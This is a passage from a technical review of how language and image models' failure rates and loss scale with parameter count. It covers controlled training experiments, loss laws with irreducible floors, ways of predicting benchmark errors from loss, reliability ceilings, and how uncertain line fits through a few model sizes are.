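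Models that learn from one another may share mistakes. Li looked at rare facts that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. The typical pair from different developers never did, while models built on the same weights did so 30% to 55% of the time. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from two other developers in 36% to 50% of such cases, which Li takes as a sign that it was trained on the output of several models. Benjamin and Lawrence did not check these results in detail, but they warn that differences in how models phrase their answers could distort comparisons between developers. If Li is right, results from different families are not always independent evidence.

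Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, adds further variation by affecting refusals, the length of answers and how well a model uses what it knows. In Li's data, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, scored like a typical model with 18 billion, probably because it often declined to answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B scored like one with 490 billion. Wu and Wei avoided this problem by using base models, which have had no post-training. Chakrabarti and Wang tested models tuned to follow instructions, so their trends combine the effects of size and tuning.

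How a model is run can matter as much as its weights. Li tested 30 pairs in which the same model answered with and without written reasoning. Reasoning added 2.3 points on average, but the change ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most, and on Li's line its gain corresponds to a twelvefold increase in parameters.

Researchers can control some of these differences by using base models, requiring an answer to every question and keeping the same reasoning setting for all sizes. They can't change the training text or undo distillation, because the developer made both choices before releasing the weights.

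## Training runs that change only the size

Researchers who train their own models can control the choices that a developer makes for a released family. If they give every size the same training examples, procedure and test, any difference in error comes from size or chance. To see how much comes from chance, they train each size several times with different random seeds, which set the starting values of the parameters and usually the order of the training examples. They can also fit a line to the errors of the smaller models and check whether it predicts the error of the largest.

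### Reasoning in pictures

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models that differ only in size and that read and write only images. Each question is printed as text in an image, and the model draws a series of new images, each adding a step of working, until one shows the answer. The models have from 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, with five seeds per size. All sizes train for the same number of steps, on about 34 million examples, and a program generates new problems throughout training.

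The measure of failure is the per-step error, which is how often the model's next picture contains a mistake when it is given a correct picture of the working so far. On the text tasks, the error is averaged over arithmetic expressions, multiplication of four-digit numbers and questions about 300 made-up people. In curve tracing, the model follows one of several crossing curves from a letter to a number, and a step is wrong if the newly drawn pixels overlap too little with the right ones. Chu and colleagues fitted a line to the median errors of the four smaller sizes, up to 130 million parameters, and used it to predict the error at 458 million.

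| Task | β | Predicted error | Measured error | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text tasks | 0.360 | 3.8% | 3.7% | −2% (−26% to +23%) |
| Curve tracing | 0.340 | 12.6% | 13.6% | +8% (−4% to +24%) |

On the text tasks, the error fell from 17.4% at 7.6 million parameters to 6.4% at 130 million, a factor of 2.7 for a 17-fold increase in size. If the trend held, cutting the error another tenfold, to 0.64% or about one wrong step in 160, would take 10^(1/0.36), or about 600, times the parameters. That would be a 78-billion-parameter model for a narrow set of exercises.

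### What a close prediction proves

The line is less certain than the 2% miss suggests, because the runs at each size differed enough that the 90% interval extends from 26% below the prediction to 23% above it. Over the 3.5-fold increase from 130 to 458 million parameters, those limits correspond to slopes of about 0.6 and 0.2. Cutting errors tenfold takes about 50 times the parameters at a slope of 0.6 and 100,000 times at 0.2. The test does rule out that improvement stopped at 130 million parameters, since the error would then have been two-thirds higher than predicted.

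The 8% makes the curve-tracing result look better than it is. The measured median lies outside the prediction's 90% interval of 11.3% to 13.4%. Chu and colleagues still call the prediction accurate, because the interval around the measurement overlaps with the interval around the prediction. When they add the largest model to the fit, the exponent drops from 0.340 to 0.324, and cutting the failure rate tenfold requires a model about 1,200 times larger instead of about 870. If the miss is the start of a bend in the curve, the exponent above 130 million parameters is nearer 0.28, and the same cut requires a model about 3,700 times larger.

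The models learned to trace curves, solve mazes and count dots, but Chu and colleagues left mazes and dot counting out of the fit because performance on them had levelled off by 33 million parameters. The line therefore describes only curve tracing, where size still made a difference.

The format of the answer can matter more than the number of parameters. In a separate comparison on word problems, models that drew their working solved 3.7% of problems at 7.6 million parameters, 47.8% at 33 million and 78.6% at 130 million. With the same architecture, problems and training budget, models that had to draw the answer at once solved 0.5%, 1.1% and 1.2% at the same sizes. The Survival Game's school arithmetic test allowed no working, so it could understate the benefit of size.

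### Two designs of image classifier

Alnemari and colleagues trained 90 networks to sort tiny photographs into 100 classes, using five random seeds at each of 18 sizes. They set the size by changing only the width of the layers. Eight of the sizes belong to ScaleCNN, a plain convolutional network with 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. The other ten, from 214,000 to 19.8 million parameters, belong to MobileNetV2, a design meant to keep computation low.

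As the networks grew, ScaleCNN's error fell from 58.3% to 24.7%, with an exponent of 0.156, and MobileNetV2's fell from 48.1% to 29.9%, with an exponent of 0.106. At these rates, halving the error takes about 85 times as many parameters in ScaleCNN and about 690 times as many in MobileNetV2. Both designs were trained on the same images, so the difference in exponent comes from the networks. Alnemari and colleagues suspect that many of MobileNetV2's parameters are in connecting layers that add little capacity when the network is narrow.

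The exponents hardly varied between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.002 and 0.001, so the slopes are repeatable. But ScaleCNN's error curves around the fitted line, from about 9% above it at the smallest size to as much as 6% below it in the middle and 6% above it at the largest size. The exponent between neighbouring sizes falls from 0.23 for the smallest networks to about 0.10 for the largest. More seeds would narrow the margin of error on the average slope without removing this bend.

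The error rates published by Alnemari and colleagues can be used to test extrapolation to a larger network, although they did not hold one out themselves. A line fitted to the six smallest ScaleCNN sizes, up to 1.2 million parameters, has an R² of 0.98 and predicts an error of 21.0% at 4.7 million. The measured error is 24.7%, which is 18% higher than predicted. The standard deviation between seeds at that size is only 0.2 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The extrapolation covers a fourfold increase in size, about the same as in the picture experiment.

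Among the smallest MobileNetV2 models, the exponent falls from 0.44 to 0.08, then rises to 0.23. All five seeds gave the same pattern, so the irregularity is real. It may arise because layer widths have to be whole numbers. Among the largest models, going from 9 million to 19.8 million parameters raised accuracy by only 0.14 points, less than the variation between seeds. The network had stopped improving, but the small training set of 50,000 images may be as much the cause as the design.

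Increasing the network from 1.5 to 2.4 million parameters raised average accuracy by 1.1 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was about 1 point at both sizes. If each size were trained only once, the smaller network would score higher roughly one time in four. Released language model families usually include only one run per size, so small differences in accuracy between sizes may be due to chance.

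### Which mistakes remain

Alnemari and colleagues conclude that changing a network's size changes which images it gets wrong, as well as how many. Of the images that either the smallest or the largest ScaleCNN misclassified, both misclassified only 35%. For two runs of the smallest network with different seeds, the overlap was 70%.

Most of that difference arises because the small network makes more mistakes. Even if it repeated every mistake the large one makes, the overlap would be only 42%. An overlap of 35% means that, out of 100 test images, both networks get about 21 wrong, the small one alone gets another 37 wrong, and the large one alone gets another 3 wrong. By comparison, two small networks trained from different seeds each get about 10 wrong that the other gets right. Replacing the small network with the large one should add a few new mistakes but remove far more.

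Accuracy rose from 10% to 53% on the five hardest classes and from 78% to 94% on the five easiest. Failure rates therefore fell by a factor of 3.6 in the easiest classes and only 1.9 in the hardest, with exponents of about 0.24 and 0.12 respectively. Alnemari and colleagues describe the gains as concentrated in the hardest classes, which is true in percentage points but not for these factors. The difference in exponents may explain part of the bend in the overall line, because once most of the errors that fall quickly are gone, the total falls at the slower rate of those that remain.

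Calibration did not improve steadily with accuracy. The smallest ScaleCNN was right 42% of the time with an average confidence of 42.5%, while the 1.2-million-parameter network was right 72% of the time with an average confidence of 83%. A user who relied on the stated confidence would therefore be misled more by the more accurate network.

### Controlled suites of language models

Language models cost far more to train, and the available suites give up one kind of control to gain another. *PolyPythias* (2025) offers ten seeds at each of five sizes, trained on the same text and with the same settings as Pythia, but its largest model has only 410 million parameters. Repeated runs make it possible to spot one that went badly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), which compares seeds in several suites, excludes any Pythia run whose loss exceeds the median by more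 than 0.01 per byte of text, leaving six runs at 14 million parameters and nine at 31 million.

Apple's researchers trained much larger models for *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, up to 17 billion parameters, and varied the number of training tokens per parameter. This let them separate the effect of size from that of text. In the notation used here, with D for the number of training tokens, their formula is

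−log(1 − ε) = A·N^(−β) + B·D^(−γ),

where A, B, β and γ are constants for each benchmark. When failures are rare, the left side is almost equal to ε. If D stays fixed, only the first term shrinks as the model grows, so the failure rate levels off at a value that depends on the amount of text. Training every size on the same examples is thus a good way to isolate the effect of size, but a straight line from such an experiment cannot continue forever if the formula is right. It could also understate what developers achieve when they increase the text along with the model.

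The Apple team tested its fit by predicting the accuracy of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model in the fit. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K. A forecast can look better when stated as an accuracy than as a failure rate. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely ending to a passage, accuracy was about 80% and the average error was 3 points, which is less than 4% of the accuracy but about 15% of the failure rate.

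The effect of size also depended on the training text. When the team trained a second set of models on web text alone, models of every size did no better than guessing on code and mathematics.

The Delphi suite extrapolates much further, but it does so for loss rather than accuracy. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project recorded its forecast in advance and predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, using models trained with at most a 300th of that model's compute. Accuracy stays near chance in the smaller runs, so forecasts of benchmark scores need a second step that converts probabilities into right and wrong answers. Delphi's larger models also trained on more text, and according to *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty*, slopes from such suites combine the effects of size and data.

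Forecasts of Delphi's loss get less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Meta Models* (2026) compared several forecasting methods on the seven largest runs. The best method missed by 0.005 at 10^21 calculations, 0.006 at 10^22 and 0.032 at 10^23. Only one run used the highest budget, so chance may account for some of the increase.

Smooth averages can also hide tasks that don't improve with size. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that some benchmarks stop improving as models grow and some get worse, even when average loss falls smoothly. The Apple paper describes a similar finding for GPT-4. OpenAI successfully predicted its average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute, but results on individual problems did not always improve with size.

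### Applying the results to much larger models

These experiments are better evidence than released families that adding parameters reduces failures, because better data or a newer recipe cannot explain the improvement. They also show that the size of the effect varies. The exponent differs between two classifiers trained on the same photographs, and on word problems larger models have almost no advantage when they cannot write out their working.

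A thousandfold increase from 458 million parameters gives 458 billion, well within the range of current language models. The fitted line predicts that a picture model of this size would have a per-step error of about 0.3% on the text tasks. The variation between seeds implies a slope between 0.2 and 0.6, which would put the error between 0.9% and 0.06%. Even this range assumes that the slope stays constant over the thousandfold increase, but in ScaleCNN the slope changed over a much smaller increase in size.

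The picture experiment was designed around arithmetic problems that each have one right answer and that a program can generate in any number. Broad text is more difficult because a fact on the web may appear only once, and a benchmark may contain wrong answers. Errors from these sources may fall at a different rate from multiplication mistakes as models grow, or may not fall at all. Developers of large models also change more than size, and such changes can reduce errors too. Reinforcement learning raised the 130-million-parameter picture model's score on word problems from 23.7% to 84.6% without adding parameters.

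The projection of 10^26 parameters for general text assumes that a line stays straight while model size grows by a factor of about 10^15. Chu and colleagues tested their line over a 3.5-fold increase in size, and the result fell outside the 90% interval for one of their two predictions.

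## How error scaling compares with loss scaling

Researchers have measured loss over a much wider range of model sizes than any failure rate, so arguments about the limits of larger models often start from loss. Some critics take its slow decline as proof that reliable language models would cost too much to build. That conclusion depends on how much of the loss a better model could eliminate, and on how loss relates to wrong answers.

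### Two laws for loss

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described loss as a set of power laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For a model with N parameters and ample training text, the law is

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.075.

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, restate the law in this form and give the other exponents as 0.095 for training tokens and 0.05 for compute. The formula gives a loss of 2.35 for 1 billion parameters and 1.98 for 10 billion. It sets no minimum above zero, so at 10^26 parameters the loss would be 0.12. A model with that loss would typically give the actual next token of a web page a probability of 88%, but people's word choice is far too varied to predict that well.

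Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind included a lower limit in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the "Chinchilla" paper. Their law combines parameters and training tokens, D, in one formula:

L = E + A/N^λ + B/D^μ.

E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, refitted the formula to Hoffmann's data and got E = 1.817, A = 478, λ = 0.347, B = 2,144 and μ = 0.367.

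Kaplan's results implied that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models, while Hoffmann's implied that they should increase parameters and text at about the same rate. Much of this disagreement comes from whether N includes the embedding table, which holds a large share of a small model's parameters. When Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models and left the embedding out of N, the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.74, close to Kaplan's 0.73. When they included it, parameters and text grew at nearly equal rates, as Hoffmann had found.

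Poor tuning can also distort a loss law. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the number of combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, tried at each size. No law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations. One appeared with 64, but it predicted the loss of larger models accurately only with 256. The smallest models were the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 8% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28% at 134 million. If a study gives every size the same brief search, its smallest models will probably end up furthest from their best loss, which makes loss appear to fall faster with size than it does.

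### Irreducible loss and the measured slope

Even a perfect model of text has a loss of E, because writers have a choice of words. Similarly, the best possible prediction for a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6 and still has a loss of ln 6, or 1.79, on every roll. A model with loss L can therefore improve by at most L − E, which is called the reducible loss.

The next table shows the total loss that the refitted constants predict for models with unlimited training text. The last column gives the exponent of the plain power law that would connect the total loss at each size to the total loss at the next.

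| Parameters | Reducible loss | Total loss | Apparent exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.796 | 2.613 | 0.080 |
| 1 billion | 0.358 | 2.175 | 0.041 |
| 10 billion | 0.161 | 1.978 | 0.020 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 1.889 | 0.009 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 1.850 | |

Each tenfold increase in size cuts the reducible loss by 55%, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.347. The total loss falls by 17% with the first increase, then by 9%, 4% and 2%. Fitting a plain power law to the total loss at the first two sizes gives an exponent of 0.080, which is close to Kaplan's 0.075 but less than a quarter of the true value. A power law fitted to the first three sizes has an R² of 0.97, so a high R² does not show that the exponent is right.

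The same thing happens with real models. When Barkeshli and colleagues left the floor out of a fit to six Pythia models, the exponent changed by nearly a factor of two and the average squared error became almost ten times as large. They point out that total loss should form a curve on a log-log plot, although papers often draw a straight line. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports a compute exponent of about 0.03 for the larger training runs. It explains that Hoffmann's figure of about 0.15 is higher because it applies only to the reducible part of the loss.

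The floor is hard to measure because nobody has a perfect model of text. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* extrapolates from released models to a working value of 0.593 bits per byte, for text with only 512 bytes of context. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi-K2-Base has a loss of 0.638, and the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro has 0.682. Kimi's total loss is only 6% lower than DeepSeek's, but with a floor of 0.593 its reducible loss is half as large. If the true floor were 0.62, it would be less than a third as large. Small errors in the floor therefore greatly change comparisons between strong models.

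Hoffmann's law also conflicts with Zhan and colleagues' projection that the failure decay rate α will reach 3 for general text at 10^26 parameters. They based that projection on next-word prediction, the same task that loss measures. With the refitted constants, limited size adds 0.081 to the loss at 72 billion parameters and only 0.001 at about 2 × 10^16. At that size, the model's probabilities would be almost those of a perfect predictor, so its ranking of next words, and therefore α, could improve very little with more parameters. Under this law, α should reach 3 well before 10^26 parameters or never. The law could fail at such sizes, since this calculation also goes far beyond the data.

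### The argument from small exponents

Coveney and Succi compare language models with computer simulations, in which researchers know how quickly errors shrink as they add resources. In a common type of grid method, the error falls with the square of the number of points along a line, so halving the error takes 1.4 times as many points. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, need four times as many samples to halve it. For language models, Coveney and Succi use an exponent of 0.1, which they consider generous.

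Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) explain in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* that halving the loss at that exponent takes 2^10, or 1,024, times the resources. Both papers conclude that such growth is unsustainable. Coveney and Succi write that raising reliability to scientific standards is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

They acknowledge that 0.1 is impressive for such a hard problem. A passage of 1,000 letters is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, where an ordinary grid method would do far worse. They limit their argument to plain language models and leave out reasoning models.

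Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) makes a similar argument about compute. At Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The paper adds that Hoffmann's curve is even worse than a power law because it flattens on a log-log plot. But total loss flattens on such a plot whenever it has a floor, even if the reducible part keeps following a power law. Unlike Coveney and Succi, the paper argues that the economic benefits of better models could grow much faster than their technical scores.

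### Does the floor count as error?

Critics of the argument say the floor is a property of text and should not count against the model. Succi and colleagues attribute this objection to Liu, Liu and Gore, who study why loss follows power laws. If the reducible loss falls with an exponent of about 1/3, as in Hoffmann's law, it halves each time the parameter count grows by a factor of about 8 (2^3).

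In reply, Succi and colleagues calculate how the floor affects the slope of the total loss. Relative to the loss at N = 1, they write the total as

p + (1 − p)·N^(−1/3),

where p is the floor's share. The slope on a log-log plot starts near 1/3 and sinks towards zero once the floor exceeds the reducible part, which happens at N = ((1 − p)/p)^3. If p is 1%, this is about a million; if p is 10%, it is 729. They argue that p is well above 1% in practice, so large models are far beyond this point and the exponent of 1/3 is no longer relevant to them.

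The flattening is real. With the refitted constants, p is only about 0.4%, but the floor still exceeds the reducible loss beyond around 9 million parameters, far below the size of current models. A model can still be improving when its total loss is nearly flat. If one predictor's loss on a fair die is 0.04 above the minimum of 1.79 and another's is 0.02 above it, the second has half the excess loss but only 1% less total loss. Halving the total loss of a model with 1 billion parameters is also impossible with any amount of resources, because its loss in the table above is 2.175, and half of that is 1.09, well below the floor of 1.817.

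Succi and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that better models require far more resources. The figure of 8 covers only parameters and assumes unlimited text. To halve both reducible terms in Hoffmann's law, developers need about 7.4 times the parameters and 6.6 times the text, and so about 49 times the compute. A tenfold reduction takes about 400,000 times the compute. That is much less than the small exponents suggest, but developers could not achieve many such reductions in a row.

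Succi and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect small exponents. Sharma and Kaplan had proposed that the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent directions in which the data vary. With d around 100, the exponent would be 0.04, and irregular data would lower it further. The theory treats the data as points on a continuous surface, and Barkeshli and colleagues question whether that applies to sequences of separate tokens. They trained small models on random walks around a network of about 8,000 linked points, which has no obvious surface of this kind. The reducible loss still followed a power law, with an exponent of about 1.0. On web text, similar small models had exponents of about 0.35 or 0.50, depending on how the researchers adjusted the training settings to the model's width.

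The exponents have no agreed explanation. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) suggests that different theories may describe different stages of training. Early on, the statistics of language would determine how loss falls with the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.14 to 0.19. Later, loss would fall as training time to the power −1/3 and depend much less on the data.

### Why neither exponent is a failure rate

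Even the reducible loss does not measure how often a model is wrong. It is an average over every token, including punctuation and predictable words, but whether an answer is correct may depend on one number or name. Suppose a model always names Canberra as the capital of Australia but is equally likely to begin its answer with "Canberra" or "The". Its average loss on that first token is at least 0.69, even though its answer is always correct.

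Coveney and Succi themselves call loss a "pseudo-metric", because a slightly wrong next word is often harmless and zero loss may not be desirable. A small loss exponent is therefore weaker evidence that a model's answers will be unreliable. Measured error exponents do not consistently match either loss exponent. In controlled runs, they were about 0.35 for models that reason in pictures and 0.11 to 0.16 for image classifiers.

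An invented example shows how the same fall in loss can produce very different error curves. Suppose the average loss on the tokens of the right answer falls by 0.2 each time the model becomes ten times larger, and consider three tests:

- **Long answer:** The model samples an answer of ten tokens, all of which must be right. If each has a loss of L, the chance of success is e^(−10L).
- **Equal questions:** Each question has two options, and the model picks the one it considers more probable. It is right when the correct option has a probability above 0.5, which means a loss below 0.69. All the questions have the same loss.
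- **Mixed questions:** The format is the same, but the losses on individual questions spread up to 0.4 either side of the average, with most of them near the middle.

| Parameters | Average loss | Long answer: failures | Equal questions: failures | Mixed questions: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 billion | 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 10 billion | 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 73% |
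| 100 billion | 0.6 | 99.8% | 0% | 29% |
| 1 trillion | 0.4 | 98.2% | 0% | 4% |

As models get larger, the failure rate stays almost flat on the long answer, drops suddenly on the equal questions, and follows an S-shaped curve on the mixed questions. Someone who saw only the three smallest models would wrongly conclude that size makes no difference on the equal questions. The flat curve is just as misleading, because the failure rate would drop to 39% if the loss on the long answer fell to 0.05.

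### Predicting error from loss

Since the relation varies so much between tests, researchers usually fit it to data. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of text. They used a version of Hoffmann's law to predict loss, then converted it into an average failure rate over 17 tests with the formula

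ε = u − v·e^(−g·L),

where u, v and g are fitted constants. The lower the loss already is, the more errors a further reduction removes. If g is 1, for example, going from a loss of 2.1 to 2.0 removes 2.7 times as many errors as going from 3.1 to 3.0. Because loss cannot fall below E, the formula also implies a lowest possible failure rate of u − v·e^(−g·E), which need not be zero.

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the predicted averages had a relative error between 0.05% and 2.9%, depending on the training text. The models used for the fit took only a twentieth as much compute. Individual tests were much harder to predict. On HellaSwag, the predicted failure rate was off by 26% to 82%. Irregularities in single tests probably cancel out in the average. The accuracy also depended on including a fairly large model in the fit. When Gadre and colleagues left out the one with 1.4 billion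 parameters, the 0.05% error grew to 10.6%.

The 17 tests were also a favourable selection from a set of 46. Gadre and colleagues kept only those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten percentage points above guessing. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined all 46 separately and found that only 18, or 39%, followed a close linear trend after the loss was suitably transformed. On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse as loss fell, changed direction, or stayed flat and then jumped. Many of these irregular curves may come from models too small for the test, so 39% is not an estimate of how often such predictions would work for today's large models.

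Changing the text used to measure loss can even reverse a comparison between models. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two of the collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of questions in conversation. The RedPajama models scored better at a given loss on C4 text, but the C4 models scored better at a given loss on program code.

Loss is a better guide when the training data stay the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, design and tokenizer. Comparing losses therefore helps a developer choose between two designs, but it doesn't show how many mistakes a model will make at a loss that no model has yet reached.

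### Fitting test scores directly

Apple's researchers avoided loss altogether in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Besides the formula for parameters and tokens, they fitted a simpler one to models with 20 training tokens per parameter:

−log(1 − ε) = A·C^(−c),

where C is training compute, and A and c are constants for each test. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero.

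This formula gives an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Suppose the left side halves at each step, from 8 to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The failure rate then goes from 99.97% to 98%, 86%, 63%, 39% and 22%. Once failures are rare, each step roughly halves the failure rate, which then follows a power law. The slope measured among weak models can therefore be much flatter than the slope among strong ones, even if the same formula holds for both.

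On larger models left out of the fit, this direct formula's accuracy predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Two methods that first predicted the model's loss on the answers, then used it to predict accuracy, were off by 4.4 and 4.7 points, which the team attributes to errors that build up over the two steps. The direct formula has no minimum failure rate, so it predicts that enough compute would eliminate every failure. The team acknowledges that wrong or ambiguous benchmark answers make this impossible, and offers a version with a maximum score below 100%.

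In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 models, most of them post-trained, and estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve in log compute that could level off below a perfect score. It predicted the scores of the next generation of models slightly better than more flexible alternatives did.

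At 10^24 calculations, roughly what training a 7-billion-parameter model on Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens would take, the curves imply these failure rates for the best models:

| Benchmark | Main skill | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 17% |
| BBH | Varied reasoning | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | 44% |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | 46% |
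| MUSR | Reasoning over long stories | 47% |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 58% |

These limits apply to the training methods of the time. When Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to earlier models and tested the curves on later ones, the limits for four benchmarks hardly moved, but the limit for mathematics kept rising at the same compute. Post-training also matters more for some skills than for others. Base models were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so two models with the same pretraining loss can have very different failure rates on those last two, depending on their post-training.

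### Reliability ceilings

A score can also level off because the question does not contain enough information to determine the answer. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Subhabrata Majumdar defines the reliability ceiling of a task as

R* = 1 − H(Y|X)/H(Y).

X is the prompt and Y is the desired output. H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the prompt, and H(Y|X) measures the uncertainty that remains once the prompt is known. For example, if a prompt narrows 16 equally likely outputs to 2, the uncertainty falls from 4 bits to 1, and R* is 0.75.

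Majumdar proves that no model's output can carry a larger share of the information about Y than this, whatever the model's size or design. The proof assumes that the model sees only the prompt and that its random choices are independent of the desired output, so the model cannot recover information that the prompt leaves out.

Majumdar divides the missing information into two kinds. A user could supply some of it, such as a fact in a database or a fuller specification for a program. The rest depends on taste or judgement and has no fixed answer. Arithmetic and formal proofs therefore have a ceiling of 1, factual questions can reach 1 with enough context, and creative writing always stays below 1.

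R* is not a success rate, however. In the example with two remaining outputs, a model that picks one at random matches the desired output 50% of the time, although R* is 0.75. If the user would accept either output, the model never fails. Majumdar similarly argues that because many programs can meet the same specification, the ceiling for code is 1 only if every program that passes the tests counts as correct. A low ceiling can thus come from a test that accepts too few answers, as when the Survival Game counts "swarm" as a failure because the original text has "wasp".

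As evidence, Majumdar compares benchmarks on which the leading models now have similar scores. The best scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum in most writing tests. This fits the theory, although writing scores also depend on the judge and the grading scale. Majumdar notes that nobody can observe the ceiling directly and that estimating it from limited data is an open problem.

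The theory also leads to a revised loss law, which replaces the sum of the two reducible terms in Hoffmann's formula with the larger of them. Under this law, extra parameters barely reduce loss when training text is the bottleneck. The revised law needs stronger assumptions, including that the patterns shared across tasks weaken as a power law and that weaker patterns take up more of the model's capacity. Its irreducible loss is H(Y|X), averaged over the training tasks, and users can lower part of it by supplying more context. For example, if a user asks how to change a setting without saying which version of the software they have, even a perfect model will sometimes give the wrong instructions, and stating the version would prevent those errors without a larger model.

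## How far a line through a few sizes can be trusted

Most studies of open families fit a line to loss, error or a decay rate measured at three to eight sizes. With so few points, a single unusual model can move a forecast by several powers of ten. Standard statistics can put a margin of error on such a line, but only by assuming that the true trend is straight.

### Degrees of freedom

A straight line has two unknowns, its slope and its height, so a line can fit any two points exactly. A family with only two sizes, such as OLMo 3 in the probe study, therefore gives a slope but can't show whether the trend is straight. A third size leaves one piece of information (one degree of freedom) for measuring how far the points scatter around the line, and n sizes leave n − 2.

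R² is almost always high when a quantity rises steadily with size. Take three sizes equally spaced on the logarithmic axis, with values 0, m and 1, where m is between 0 and 1. The best line has

R² = 0.75 / (m² − m + 1).

When a line is fitted to three evenly spaced points, R² is still 0.75 even if the whole rise comes in one step. If the first step's share of the rise is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, R² averages 0.91.

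R² and the number of sizes, n, determine how uncertain the slope is. The standard error, as a fraction of the slope, is √((1/R² − 1)/(n − 2)). The half-width of a 95% interval is the standard error multiplied by a value from Student's t-distribution, and that value is very large when there are few degrees of freedom. The table assumes a measured error exponent β of 0.3 and an R² of 0.95.

| Sizes | Multiplier | 95% interval for β | Growth in size for a tenfold cut in errors |
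|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | −0.57 to 1.17 | 7 times to no limit |
| 4 | 4.30 | 0.09 to 0.51 | 90 to 100 billion times |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.17 to 0.43 | 220 to 580,000 times |
| 6 | 2.78 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 340 to 78,000 times |
| 8 | 2.45 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 510 to 21,000 times |

With three sizes, R² has to exceed 0.994 before the interval even rules out a slope of zero.

Testing more sizes does not settle which curve is right. Alnemari and colleagues, who trained image classifiers at eight and ten sizes, required a power law to have an R² of at least 0.9 and no systematic pattern in the distances from the line. Their ScaleCNN networks meet the first condition, with an R² of 0.965, but fail the second because their errors curve around the line. They still call the trend an approximate power law, but concede that their R² values cannot distinguish a power law from other smooth curves.

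Repeated training runs can make such a slope look more certain than it is. Across five random seeds, the 95% interval for ScaleCNN's exponent was 0.154 to 0.158. The interval is about 0.13 to 0.19 when calculated from the scatter around the line. The slopes between neighbouring sizes vary even more, from 0.23 down to 0.10.

### The range of sizes

If each point has a random error with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is

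σ / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where xᵢ is the logarithm of each size and x̄ is their average. Going from four evenly spaced sizes to eight over the same range reduces this error by only about a fifth. Doubling the range on the logarithmic axis, for example from a 10-fold to a 100-fold spread of sizes, halves it. Extra sizes are still useful for estimating σ and for spotting a bend.

The uncertainty in a forecast grows with distance from the data. At a size whose logarithm is x₀, the standard error of the line's height is

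σ·√(1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Far from the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of powers of ten between the forecast and the middle of the data. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) illustrates this with artificial training runs. Its widening error band is calculated for a power law with a known floor. Estimating the floor adds uncertainty, and changing the training data can produce a different curve.

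A curve with more constants needs more model sizes to fit it. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) calculates intervals at extrapolated points by combining the uncertainty in all the fitted constants, then applying the t-value for n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of fitted points and p is the number of constants. A power law with a floor has three constants, so fitting it to four sizes leaves one degree of freedom.

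### Models that share their errors

These formulas treat the error at each size as independent, but models in one family share training data, design choices and test questions. An error that affects every size equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope, but an error shared only by neighbouring sizes distorts the slope. On several tasks, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both had a lower failure decay rate than expected from the smaller models. If one cause, such as the training recipe for large models, affected both, the second low point adds little evidence to the first.

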